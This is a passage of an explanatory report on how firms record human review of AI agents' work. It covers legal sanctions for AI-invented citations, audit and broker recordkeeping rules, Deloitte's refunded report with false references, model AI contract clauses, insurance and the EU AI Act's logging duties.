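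Supervisors can also be penalized. In *Hill v. Workday* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Magistrate Judge Peter Kang held that a supervising lawyer should at minimum read and understand every pleading and check its citations. He fined Lenden Webb primarily for failing to oversee a colleague. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes such a fine as apparently rare. Opposing counsel cannot be relied on to flag false citations either. The government's answering brief in *LNU* did not mention them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, according to Steptoe's *AI Hallucination Sanctions*, both sides filed citations that AI had invented, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

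### What an approval proves

A click on "approve" shows that someone using a particular account let the action proceed, but not whether that person read anything first. If a firm offers the click as proof of supervision, it does not by itself show that the supervisor made the reasonable efforts the rules require.

In *Ayinde*, the solicitor answered the paralegal's request for approval with "You can send it, but change 'me' to 'we' and 'I' to 'we'". He had plainly read the draft, but he let it go out without an explanation for five cases that nobody could find. In *Lacey*, the K&L Gates partner had commented on the brief's argument and factual examples without checking any citations. An edit is therefore good evidence that a reviewer considered the passage they changed, but weak evidence that they considered anything else.

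Experiments in other fields have measured how often people accept a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system and that the radiologists could reject. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

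Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a similar effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events but failed six times. Those students missed 41% of the six events, while students without the aid missed 3%.

Neither experiment involved lawyers or AI agents, so the percentages can't be carried over to a law firm. A lawyer can also look up a citation and get a definite answer, which a radiologist reading a scan cannot. But people in both experiments were trying to do the task well and still overlooked errors when a machine had offered an answer or stayed silent. A firm therefore can't assume that qualified, conscientious reviewers will notice mistakes.

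### Evidence of real review

Better evidence would link a named reviewer to each item that could be wrong. For a brief, that would be a list of citations showing who opened each case, when, which page supports the argument, and what the reviewer changed. An entry for the missing case in *Lacey* might have read "not found on Westlaw, removed". Research services often keep their own histories of the documents a user opens, which an opponent would find harder to dismiss than a checklist the firm filled in. As with hospital charts, a record that someone opened a document does not prove that they read it, but a note of the supporting passage is better evidence that they did.

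Timing can disprove a claimed review more easily than it can prove one. At four minutes each, the 27 citations in *Lacey* would take 108 minutes to check. If a lawyer received the final draft at 11:30 and filed it at noon, that lawyer did not check them all, even if the record shows an approval. A time entry of 12 minutes for "review brief" would be equally damaging. A long entry is weaker evidence that the lawyer did check them, because the lawyer may have spent the time on something else.

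For work that agents do in bulk, a firm can compare what reviewers correct with what they should have corrected. Suppose a partner approves 1,000 agent-drafted letters without changing any, and an independent check of a random sample finds errors in 5% of the sample. The partner probably missed errors in about 50 letters. If the sample contained no errors, the 100% approval rate would not be suspicious. Firms could also give reviewers test drafts with planted mistakes, provided the drafts never reach a client or a court. Such tests show how well the firm's review works in general, but a client with a complaint about one letter would still need the record for that letter.

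The consultancy's partner would need much less than a citation table to show review. A log showing that the partner opened the laboratory's quote, together with a message in which the partner asked why it was $8,000 over the limit, would be convincing evidence. These records would also show that the partner knew the price, which could count against the consultancy.

### Agent traces in the client's file

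A client who changes lawyers, or wants to sue the old one, can ask for the file. Model Rule 1.16(d) requires a lawyer whose work has ended to hand over the papers and property the client is entitled to, but does not specify which ones. In Formal Opinion 471 (2015), the ABA described two approaches. Most states that have considered the question entitle the client to the entire file, with limited exceptions. A minority give the client the end product, such as filed documents and correspondence, and let the lawyer keep drafts and internal notes.

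New York's highest court adopted the broader approach in *Sage Realty v. Proskauer Rose* (1997). The exceptions include documents meant for internal use, such as a lawyer's tentative first impressions of a case.

Opinion 471 predates AI agents, and Opinion 512 does not address whether their traces belong in the client's file. It is sensible for a firm to sort a trace by content, as it would paper records. Filing receipts and emails that an agent sent to an opponent are correspondence, so the client should receive them in both entire-file and end-product states. Search results and intermediate drafts would usually go to the client in an entire-file state but might stay with the lawyer in an end-product state. Instructions in which the lawyer tries out theories resemble internal notes. Even in an end-product state, the lawyer may have to hand over unfinished work if withholding it would harm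 the client, for example because a deadline is close.

Technical records are harder to classify. A logged approval looks like office administration, which lawyers can often withhold from clients, but it may also be the only evidence that a person authorised a settlement offer. A client who disputes the offer has a strong reason to want that record, and could seek it through discovery if the lawyer left it out of the file.

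The lawyer must also remove other clients' documents from a trace before handing it over. A firm could avoid most of that work by giving the agent access to one client's folder at a time and saving each trace with its matter. Saving the trace there would also preserve it if the vendor's settings delete traces after 30 days.

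## Audit working papers and broker records: rules written for reconstruction

Lawyers' rules require supervision but rarely a record of it. American rules for auditors and brokerage firms go further. Auditors of listed companies must keep working papers that show what they did and why, clearly enough for someone who didn't work on the audit to follow. Brokerage firms must store their business records so that regulators can recover the original version of any record that was later changed. Both sets of rules are much older than AI agents, and regulators have so far mostly applied the existing rules to agents.

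### The experienced-auditor test

Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to write standards for listed companies' auditors and inspect their work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, working papers must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. They must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of completion and review. The standard assumes a reader who knows auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the papers need not explain ordinary bookkeeping. The PCAOB adapted the test from a standard for government audits.

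In practice, the reader of the working papers may be an inspector, the company's next auditor or an adviser to somebody buying the company. If the papers do not show that the team carried out a procedure, the team must prove it with other persuasive evidence, and an oral explanation is not enough by itself. The partner who approved the $48,000 purchase could testify in court about what was on the screen, but an auditor could use such an account only to clarify written evidence.

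### An agent that tests 10,000 invoices

Suppose an audit firm gives an agent all 10,000 of a company's supplier invoices for 2026 and tells it to compare each with its purchase order and delivery note. The agent finishes on 20 January 2027 and flags 40. A junior auditor examines the 40 and decides that 37 are harmless. A manager reviews that work, and the firm releases its audit report on 1 March.

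The working papers have to identify the items the auditors inspected. Under AS 1215, auditors can do this by stating the selection rule, if the rule is exact. A team that looked at every cheque over $10,000 in the October payments journal can write that, because anyone with the journal could pick out the same cheques. "The invoices the agent found suspicious" is not exact, because a second run might flag 38 or 43 invoices instead of 40. The team should therefore list the 40 invoice numbers. It should also reconcile the total of the 10,000 invoices with the company's ledger, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the agent received all of them.

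The team must also keep information it has found that contradicts its final conclusion on a significant issue. If the junior auditor clears a flag on a $2 million invoice because the supplier confirmed the delivery, the team keeps both the flag and the confirmation in the working papers, along with a record of any disagreement within the team about whether the confirmation was good enough.

A vendor that deletes traces after 30 days would delete this one on 19 February, before the audit report comes out, so the firm has to export it before then. The firm must assemble the final set of papers within 14 days of releasing the report, in this case by 15 March. The limit used to be 45 days, according to a notice from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

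After 15 March, nobody may remove anything from the papers, but people may add material if they record the date, their name and the reason. A manager who discovers in April that the export left out the delivery notes could add them on those terms. Rerunning the agent in April would produce new work with an April date.

The firm must keep the papers for seven years from the report's release, until 1 March 2034. If it relied on Anthropic's copy of the session transcripts, the default six-year retention period would be more than a year too short.

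### What audit regulators have said about AI

AS 1215 does not mention AI. Existing standards still largely govern AI audit tools, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that PCAOB member Christina Ho said in November that the board had fallen behind on AI and that auditors needed guidance on documentation. A PCAOB speech that autumn, *Leading with Clarity* (2025), warned that unclear standards might drive firms back to less effective manual methods.

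The Trump administration gave the PCAOB new leadership in February 2026. Commenters then urged the board in dozens of letters to put AI at the top of its agenda, along with private equity's growing stake in accounting firms (Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026)). The board updated its agendas around the start of October, according to Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026), but an agenda does not specify which records a firm must keep from an invoice run.

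In *AI in audit* (2025), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), divides records about an AI tool between a firm's central files and the papers for each audit. The central files should explain how the firm developed and tested the tool, when its use is appropriate, and when the firm approved and retired each version. The papers for each audit should record the version of the tool and model, any settings the team changed, the data or prompts it entered, and how it used the output. If the software blocks every version except the latest approved one, the firm can document that control centrally instead of writing the version number in each set of papers.

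For the invoice agent, the instruction to compare three documents would belong in the audit's own papers, and the results of the firm's trials of the agent could stay in the central files. Those results may be crucial evidence in a later dispute, so the firm should keep them for as long as it keeps the papers that refer to them.

The FRC does not treat its guidance as new requirements, and it warns that too much documentation takes time away from the audit. Under the guidance, a team that informally asks a chatbot about the firm's methods may not have to document the question, provided an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit report without that record.

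In March 2026 the FRC addressed AI agents in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) reports that PwC and Deloitte were already adopting agents for tasks such as analysing financial statements. The FRC guidance deals mainly with the quality of the work, but its examples also specify what auditors write down. It advises firms to choose "control points" at which a person reviews intermediate output or authorises the next step. The firm would need an approval record for each decision at those points.

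### Locked storage or a complete history

SEC Rule 17a-4 governs how, and for how long, US broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) must keep their records. Before the SEC (2022) amended the rule, firms that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that many firms actually ran their business on systems that changed constantly.

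Firms can now choose between WORM and a time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change to a record and every deletion, the date and time of each action and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible. It must also preserve enough information to re-create the original record. Firms may identify people by a unique code instead of a name, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). The amendments took effect on 3 January 2023, and firms had to comply by 3 May (Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*).

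Suppose a broker's agent records an order for 500 shares at 10:02 and an employee corrects it to 50 at 10:05. With WORM, the firm stores both entries, and nobody can remove either. With the audit-trail option, the firm's screen may show only 50, provided the history contains the original 500, the time of the correction and the employee's identity. The audit-trail option is more convenient, but it protects the record only if the employee cannot also edit the history. The rule does not require a hash chain or an outside anchor.

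Firms must keep ledgers and daily records of trades for six years, and order tickets and business communications for three. All of these must be easily accessible for the first two years. Firms must keep records of the terms on which a customer opened an account until six years after the account closes. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator, sets a default of six years for records required by its rules where no other period applies.

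If an outside company stores a broker's required records, the rule also requires that company to promise in writing to permit or assist the SEC's examination of them. An AI vendor with the only copy of an order ticket would have to make the same promise. Dr Chung had no comparable promise to rely on when she needed audit data from CureMD.

### What FINRA says about agents

The *GenAI* section of FINRA's December 2025 oversight report says FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which "may include" storing logs of both and tracking which model version they used and when. It warns that outcomes can be hard to trace when agents carry out complicated tasks with many steps. It says firms may wish to consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, but does not specify what to record.

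In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, published in January 2026, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, described the kinds of agents that firms were beginning to explore, including some that execute trades. Ruppert said that agents might lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. The publication included a disclaimer that it created no new requirements.

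FINRA's latest oversight report came out on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's report again mentions agents' "limited auditability" and suggests detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. A firm that followed this advice would avoid the worst accidents, and its agents would create few of the order records that Rule 17a-4 covers most clearly, though they could still write to customers.

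FINRA had not begun formal rulemaking on AI by July 2026. According to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), the firms best prepared for future rules are those that already treat AI logs as records.

| | AS 1215 | Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to reconstruct | An experienced auditor with no connection to the job | Regulators, who must be able to obtain the original record |
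| What the record names | Who did and reviewed the work, with dates | With the audit-trail option, each change, its time and any individual responsible |
| How long firms keep it | Seven years | Three or six years for most records |
| Who inspects it | The PCAOB | The SEC and FINRA |

The two regimes protect against different failures. A perfectly preserved list of 40 invoice numbers could meet Rule 17a-4's storage requirements and still fail AS 1215, because it does not explain how the invoices were selected. A clear account of the invoice test could pass AS 1215 even if the firm's software kept no history of edits made while the team was preparing it. A firm that expects to rely on an agent's work in a dispute needs records that explain the work, along with a preserved history of changes to those records.

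### Who performed the work

AS 1215 requires audit documentation to show "who performed the work" and which "person or persons" reviewed it. Under that wording, a firm might be able to name an agent as the performer, but not as the reviewer. A second model that checked the 40 flags would therefore not replace the manager. The FRC recommends such cross-checks to catch errors, which is separate from signing off the result.

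Naming the agent as the one who performed the work would not shift responsibility to it either. The FRC's guidance leaves accountability for AI tools and audit work unchanged, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*. On the simplest reading, the person who ran the agent performed the work with a tool, as an auditor does with a spreadsheet.

But the papers should then record that the junior auditor ran a named version of the agent on 10,000 invoices on 20 January, examined the 40 it flagged and did not open the rest. If the entry were only that the junior auditor "tested 10,000 invoices", an experienced auditor would take it to mean that a person had looked at them.

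The audit trail under Rule 17a-4 names the individual behind a change "if applicable". A change that an agent makes on its own may have no such individual, and a firm could arguably leave the field blank. An examiner would then have nobody to question, so it is better to record both the agent's account and the employee who gave the instruction. A companion rule already requires order tickets to identify the employee, if any, responsible for the customer's account.

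### Whether prompts and intermediate steps are records

The audit-trail requirement in Rule 17a-4 covers the final records a firm must keep, and excludes drafts unless the firm would have to keep them anyway. In WilmerHale's example, the requirement applies to the daily record of trades, but not to each version of the information as it changes during the day. By the same reasoning, a firm would need to preserve the email an agent sent to a customer, but probably not the earlier drafts.

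A prompt is harder to classify because it may itself be a record. The rule covers communications about the firm's business, including internal ones. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) notes that AI output may count as a communication that firms must review and retain. A broker's prompt to "buy 500 shares for this client" is much like a message to a colleague on the trading desk, while a request to shorten a paragraph is not. Until regulators specify which prompts are records, a firm could reasonably keep every prompt that leads to a trade or a message to a customer.

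A footnote in AS 1215 refers to a separate, broader SEC requirement that auditors keep documents and communications beyond the working papers. It applies to material from the audit that contains conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. An agent's intermediate note that invoice 4417 duplicates invoice 4392 contains an analysis, but a log entry showing that the agent opened a folder does not. When the SEC adopted the requirement in 2003, it said that auditors generally did not have to keep superseded drafts that reflected preliminary thinking. A firm might argue that many of an agent's intermediate outputs are such drafts.

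The FRC expects audit working papers to include prompts where they are relevant. If a team has run a tool several times, the FRC lets it judge whether to document each run or only the last. Documenting only the last is sensible if the early runs failed because somebody uploaded the wrong file. It is risky if the agent flagged 65 invoices and the team reworded the instruction until the agent flagged 40, because the missing flags might include evidence against the team's conclusion. AS 1215 would require the team to keep that evidence if the issue was significant.

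Intermediate steps can also reveal an error that isn't visible in the final list. The FRC warns that an agent's version of its goal may drift during a long task because the software compresses the original instruction to save space. It lists a running record of the goal and key intermediate outputs as one safeguard. In the invoice test, such a record might show that the agent had stopped checking delivery notes after invoice 6,000. Neither American regime clearly requires a firm to keep that record, but without it the experienced auditor would see only that the agent received 10,000 invoices and returned 40.

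### Explaining what a model selected

The FRC asks whether people can understand an AI tool's behaviour well enough for its purpose. It does not expect auditors to explain the model's internal calculations, and accepts approximate explanations of how the input affected the output. For a tool that selects items to investigate, this means knowing which features of an item led to its selection.

One of the FRC's hypothetical examples shows why auditors need to know the reason for a flag. An AI tool flags several accounting entries because their values are unusual for entries with that description at that time of day. The auditors find that the values are correct, which suggests that unflagged entries with the same description might be the odd ones. They check those too and find genuine transactions with the wrong descriptions. A team that had received only a list of flagged entries would probably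 have cleared them without checking the others.

Another example describes a tool that selects sales contracts for testing. A language model searches each contract for specified signs of risk, such as a refund clause or an unusually long term, and assesses those that need judgement. Ordinary software then calculates a score from fixed weights, and every contract above a threshold goes into the sample. The auditors record which contracts the tool selected, which signs of risk each one showed and what tests they performed. An outsider could recalculate the score and dispute a particular weight, which would not be possible if the firm had simply asked a model which contracts looked risky.

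The FRC also suggests that a tool's output might include the chain of thought behind it. That reasoning could help a reviewer find the relevant passage in a contract, but it is weak evidence of why the model chose that contract, as the hint experiments by Chen, Benton and colleagues showed. A citation to the clause is more useful because a reviewer can check it.

Even a good explanation of the 40 flags would reveal little about the 9,960 invoices the agent passed. The FRC points out that an AI procedure may cover a whole population but give less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing. The audit firm could check a random sample of the unflagged invoices by hand. If it examined 300 and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them, or about 100 invoices, contained an error of the kind it had looked for. If it examined only 60, the limit would be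 about 5%, or nearly 500 invoices. The papers should list the sampled invoices and explain how the team chose them, so that an inspector can repeat the check without running the agent.

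## Deloitte's refunded report and AI clauses in service contracts

Auditors and brokers keep detailed records because regulators require it. Management consultants are mostly not subject to such rules, so a client's right to see how they produced a report depends largely on the contract. In 2025 an Australian government department learned that the consulting firm Deloitte had used language models on a report in ways the department had not approved. Deloitte used the models to write and format text, not as agents, but the department still had to find out who had used them and who had checked the result.

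### The false references

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte on 23 December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. This system penalises people on welfare who miss obligations such as looking for work. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official had tested some of the footnotes three days earlier. The official sent Deloitte nine comments about broken links, most of them caused by a stray space in the address. The references that later proved false were to books and articles without links, so testing links could not have caught them.

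On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of errors found by a welfare academic, Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and cited the article in support of a point about software design, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from a judge in *Amato*, a case about the government's automated debt-recovery scheme. The report placed the quotation in paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

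The department's released papers include a table that marks each reference "accurate" or "review required", often with a link to the real source. It lists several sources as "unable to find" and notes that one footnote mixed up two authors' first names. A table like this would have been good evidence of review if Deloitte had compiled it before 4 July.

### What Deloitte disclosed

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had agreed in advance to one use, which was analysing computer code with a ChatGPT-based tool that ran in the department's own cloud account. Deloitte had first submitted a proposal covering the risks and the tools.

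At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's internal AI platform, for two "publishing related tasks". One was to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case. For the other, the team entered its source list and draft citations and told the tool to complete them in a set style. Asking a language model to complete citations is risky because it can make up plausible details to fill gaps.

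Deloitte wrote in the same letter that it had told the employment department the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, disputed this in a letter dated 8 September, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once but described the errors as poorly transcribed citations and never attributed them to AI. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Deloitte later accepted that it had not initially told the department about the AI use, according to a copy of an Australian Financial Review article, *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

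Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, and the department published it on 3 October. In the covering letter, Deloitte said it had corrected the citations and the *Amato* summary but had not changed its findings or recommendations. It had also added the code-analysis tool to the methods section. Deloitte did not list adding the two publishing tasks among its changes, although it had blamed those uses for the errors. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page.

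A critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025), another copy of an Australian Financial Review article, argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. The released letters support only part of that argument. AI did help analyse the code, but with the department's consent, and the letters link the false references to the later publishing work. Whether the code analysis was sound is a separate question, which the department may be better placed to answer because the analysis tool ran in the department's own cloud account.

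### Who used the tools and who checked the work

| Question | Released documents | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who entered the prompts? | Deloitte's "engagement team", with no individual identified | User accounts and session logs |
| Did a model invent the books? | Deloitte attributes the citation errors to AI tools | The source list and draft citations as entered, with the output |
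| Which tool made which error? | MyAssist and ChatGPT, without a breakdown | Saved sessions from both |
| Who checked the output? | Deloitte's descriptions conflict | Reviewer's name, the time and the corrections made |

In the September letter, Deloitte said that staff had reviewed the output in accordance with their training and the firm's policies, and had corrected some errors but missed others. On 14 October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion" (Deloitte (2025)). Both statements could be true if somebody read the output but did not complete the full review Deloitte required. A dated record of the review would show what that person had checked.

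Deloitte told the government that MyAssist ran in a private cloud where unauthorised people could not read prompts or responses. This protects clients' confidential material, but it means a client needs Deloitte's cooperation to see how staff used the tool on the client's report.

The department recovered the instalment without these details. Rishniw argued that payment depended on the report meeting professional quality standards, and that one with invented sources plainly did not. A claim for the rest of the fee could depend more on the missing records. Officials told the Senate in December 2025 that they might seek more money if Deloitte had breached the government's supplier code of conduct, which the Department of Finance was still investigating.

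Finance had also asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere". A firm can answer this properly only if it can list the projects where its staff used AI. Otherwise it has to rely on what staff remember or recheck every report.

### When the consultant had disclosed its use of AI

Western Australia's government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. Deloitte disclosed in the study that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. The study cited sources that did not exist, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026 the state asked Deloitte to speed up a refund.

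The study also had arithmetic errors. Two costs totalling A$659 million appeared as A$399 million. It is unclear whether AI caused this, since people also make mistakes in spreadsheets. A general statement that the authors used AI does not help the client find out, because the client would need to know which passages and figures came from the tool and who had checked them.

Fortune (2025) reported possible AI errors in a 526-page Deloitte report that had cost the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly C$1.6 million. According to Canadian Accountant, Deloitte later admitted that AI had caused the report's false citations. In January 2026, the province revised the templates it uses to invite bids. Acting at the bidding stage is sensible because a client has more bargaining power before it chooses a supplier than after it receives a faulty report.

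### What the model clauses require

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has published optional clauses for contracts in which a supplier may use AI to do its work. The law firm Mallesons summarises them in *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*. The supplier must get written approval before using an AI system and check the quality of its outputs. The supplier must also record which AI systems it used, how it used them, what data they collected, processed and stored, and which other systems they interacted with.

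These clauses would have covered Deloitte's publishing tasks, because the approval requirement applies to any AI use in providing the service. The team would have needed consent to use AI to format the citations. But the duty to keep details of "how" the supplier used AI may not extend to full prompts and outputs. A supplier could write "used MyAssist to format references" and argue that it had complied.

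A bigger weakness is that, as Mallesons points out, the supplier must hand over the records on request only while it is still using AI to deliver the service. Deloitte delivered its report on 4 July and the errors became known on 22 August, so under that wording a request made in August might have come too late. A client can fix this by extending the duty for several years after the work ends.

The government's AI plan for the public service also requires suppliers on whole-of-government arrangements to disclose any plans to use AI, according to Oberon Review. Deloitte was hired through one such arrangement, the Management Advisory Services Panel. Central government departments must use this panel, according to the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel* (2026) guide, so a change to the panel's standard terms could affect many consulting contracts at once.

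For departments that buy an AI system as a cloud service, the DTA has a longer template, *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. The seller must notify the buyer "immediately" if it knows of or suspects an AI incident. An optional clause requires the system to be transparent enough to allow, "where possible, the AI Output to be traced back to the AI Input". Other clauses cover logging, and optional ones cover keeping documents and auditing the seller's AI records. A client commissioning a consultant's report could adapt the wording on incidents and tracing, though the template is not designed for that purpose.

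The template also lets the buyer declare something a "Significant Event", after which the seller has three business days to give formal notice. In the September letter, Deloitte argued that the errors could not have a material adverse effect on the matters listed in its contract's notification clause. Under the template, officials could ask for information without first having to persuade the seller that an event was serious.

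The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI come in a light version and a high-risk version, according to an Oregon State Bar guide. The high-risk version requires the supplier to build in automatic logging. Like the DTA's cloud template, the EU clauses are mainly for buying an AI system, so a client hiring a consultant would have to adapt them. In 2026, the US General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, proposed a clause that would require contractors to disclose the AI systems they use on a contract.

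Private companies can impose similar terms. AT&T (2025) makes its suppliers responsible for "the outcomes generated by AI" when they use it to provide services. A supplier would therefore be responsible for a false citation, but the client would still need records to find out how much of the work has similar errors.

### Terms for the $48,000 purchase

If the client in the $48,000 case could renegotiate its contract with the consultancy, it could start from the Australian clauses and make them more specific.

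| Subject | Australian wording, in summary | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Written approval before using an AI system | Approval for each type of task, including purchases |
| Human review | Quality checks on outputs | A named person opens every quote above $10,000 before the agent accepts it |
| Records | Systems used, how, and with what data | Instructions, tool calls, results and approval screens |
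| Access | On request while AI is in use | On request for seven years after the work ends |
| Incidents | Immediate notice of AI incidents, in the cloud template | Notice within one working day of any purchase above the limit |

Requiring approval for each type of task is worthwhile because the department's consent to code analysis did not cover citations. But Mallesons warns that approving each use could delay a large project. The client could approve routine drafting once and require separate consent only for actions that spend money, contact outsiders or change its data.

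A right to a complete copy of the trace entries about its own work, in the original format, would give the client most of what it needs. The client does not need to own the traces, and the consultancy has good reason to keep control of them because they may contain its methods and other clients' information. The contract should also let an independent expert inspect the remaining entries under a duty of confidentiality if the parties disagree about what is relevant.

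An audit right lets the client inspect records but does not ensure that any exist. The contract should therefore also require the consultancy to keep records and state what happens if it cannot produce them. Without a stated consequence, the client could prove that the consultancy broke its promise to keep the approval screen but struggle to prove that it lost money as a result. An English court might then award only a token sum.

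A contract could solve this by putting the burden of proof on the consultancy. If the consultancy could not produce the trace of a purchase within ten working days, it would have to prove by other means that the client had authorised the price, or pay the excess. That would settle who pays the $8,000 in the invented case. A fixed charge for each missing record would be simpler, but English courts will not enforce a charge that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest in having the record.

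### When the vendor's terms defeat the promise

Suppose the consultancy promises its client that it will keep records for seven years, but its agent vendor deletes traces after 30 days. If the client asks for the trace of the purchase three years later, the consultancy will have broken its contract. It probably has no claim against the vendor, because the vendor's terms allowed the deletion.

The same mismatch can affect disclosure. Law Insider's *Common use of AI Systems Clause in Contracts* reproduces a term that lets a supplier use AI "without specific notice to or approval from you" and change its AI systems at its discretion. If the consultancy's vendor had this term, the consultancy could not safely promise its own client that no new AI system would touch the work without written approval, because it might not find out about a new system until after the vendor had introduced it.

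Liability caps can also leave the consultancy to cover part of a loss. If the vendor's terms cap damages at the $3,000 in fees the consultancy paid that year, and the vendor's fault costs the client $8,000, the consultancy could owe the client $8,000 but recover only $3,000 from the vendor.

A consultancy should therefore read its vendor's terms before it signs the client's. A large firm may be able to negotiate the vendor's terms, and the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) offers model wording for customers, with fallback positions if the vendor refuses. The DTA's template also makes click-through terms unenforceable, so an employee can't shorten the retention period by clicking "I agree" during a software update.

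A small consultancy will often have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It can still keep its promise by exporting each trace and its approval as soon as the run ends. If the product cannot export approvals, the consultancy should promise less or use another product for purchases.

Keeping traces longer can also conflict with a promise to delete client data. Many clients want a supplier to destroy their data when a contract ends, and a trace is likely to contain some of it. The contract should state whether traces are exempt, who may open them after the project, and when the consultancy must delete them.

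### Professional indemnity insurance

Professional indemnity insurance, known in the United States as errors and omissions insurance, covers claims that a professional's mistake caused a client a loss. A policy that does not mention AI may still cover a mistake made with an AI agent, because the claim is still that the professional was negligent. But these policies commonly exclude refunds of the firm's own fees, so a repayment like Deloitte's would often not be covered.

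They also commonly exclude liability that exists only because the firm accepted an unusually strict contract. This exclusion could affect the clause that makes the consultancy pay if it cannot produce a trace. If the consultancy had supervised the agent carefully but lost the trace through a vendor's fault, an insurer might argue that the consultancy owed the $8,000 only because of the clause. The consultancy should show the clause to its insurer or broker before agreeing to it.

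Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Read literally, it could remove cover for a report even if AI was used only to format the footnotes. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to general liability policies, so they do not by themselves change a consultancy's professional cover.

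Little public evidence exists on how many professional indemnity policies contain such exclusions or how insurers have handled claims about agents. Policies and application forms are usually private, and courts have had few opportunities to interpret the new wording. A firm can check its own policy for them, including any endorsements added at renewal.

Insurers that ask about AI on their application forms give firms another reason to keep records. If a partner answers that staff use AI only for drafting while an AI purchasing agent is already placing orders, the insurer may be able to reduce or refuse payment. In Deloitte's case, the client learned about the publishing tasks only after a journalist's inquiry. A consultancy with no central list of its AI tools could just as easily give its insurer an incomplete answer unintentionally.

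There is even less evidence that insurers require logs. The closest example is a specialist product from AIUC, an American start-up that links insurance for AI agents to certification under its own standard, which includes keeping logs of what the agent does. Even without such a condition, a professional indemnity insurer will want to know what happened before it pays or defends a claim, and policies normally require the insured firm to cooperate. The consultancy would therefore need the trace for its insurer as well as its client.

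## The EU AI Act and Product Liability Directive: duties to log and to disclose

The client in the $48,000 dispute had to negotiate for a right to the agent's records. In the European Union, the AI Act will require the sellers and users of some AI systems to keep logs, whether or not their contracts mention logging. The revised Product Liability Directive gives some injured people a way to obtain such records in court, but the overlap between the two laws is limited.

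### What the AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses the system at work. If the consultancy bought its purchasing agent off the shelf, the vendor would be the provider and the consultancy the deployer. The logging duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes the logs must serve, which are to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and to help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes do not include resolving disputes between a firm and its client.

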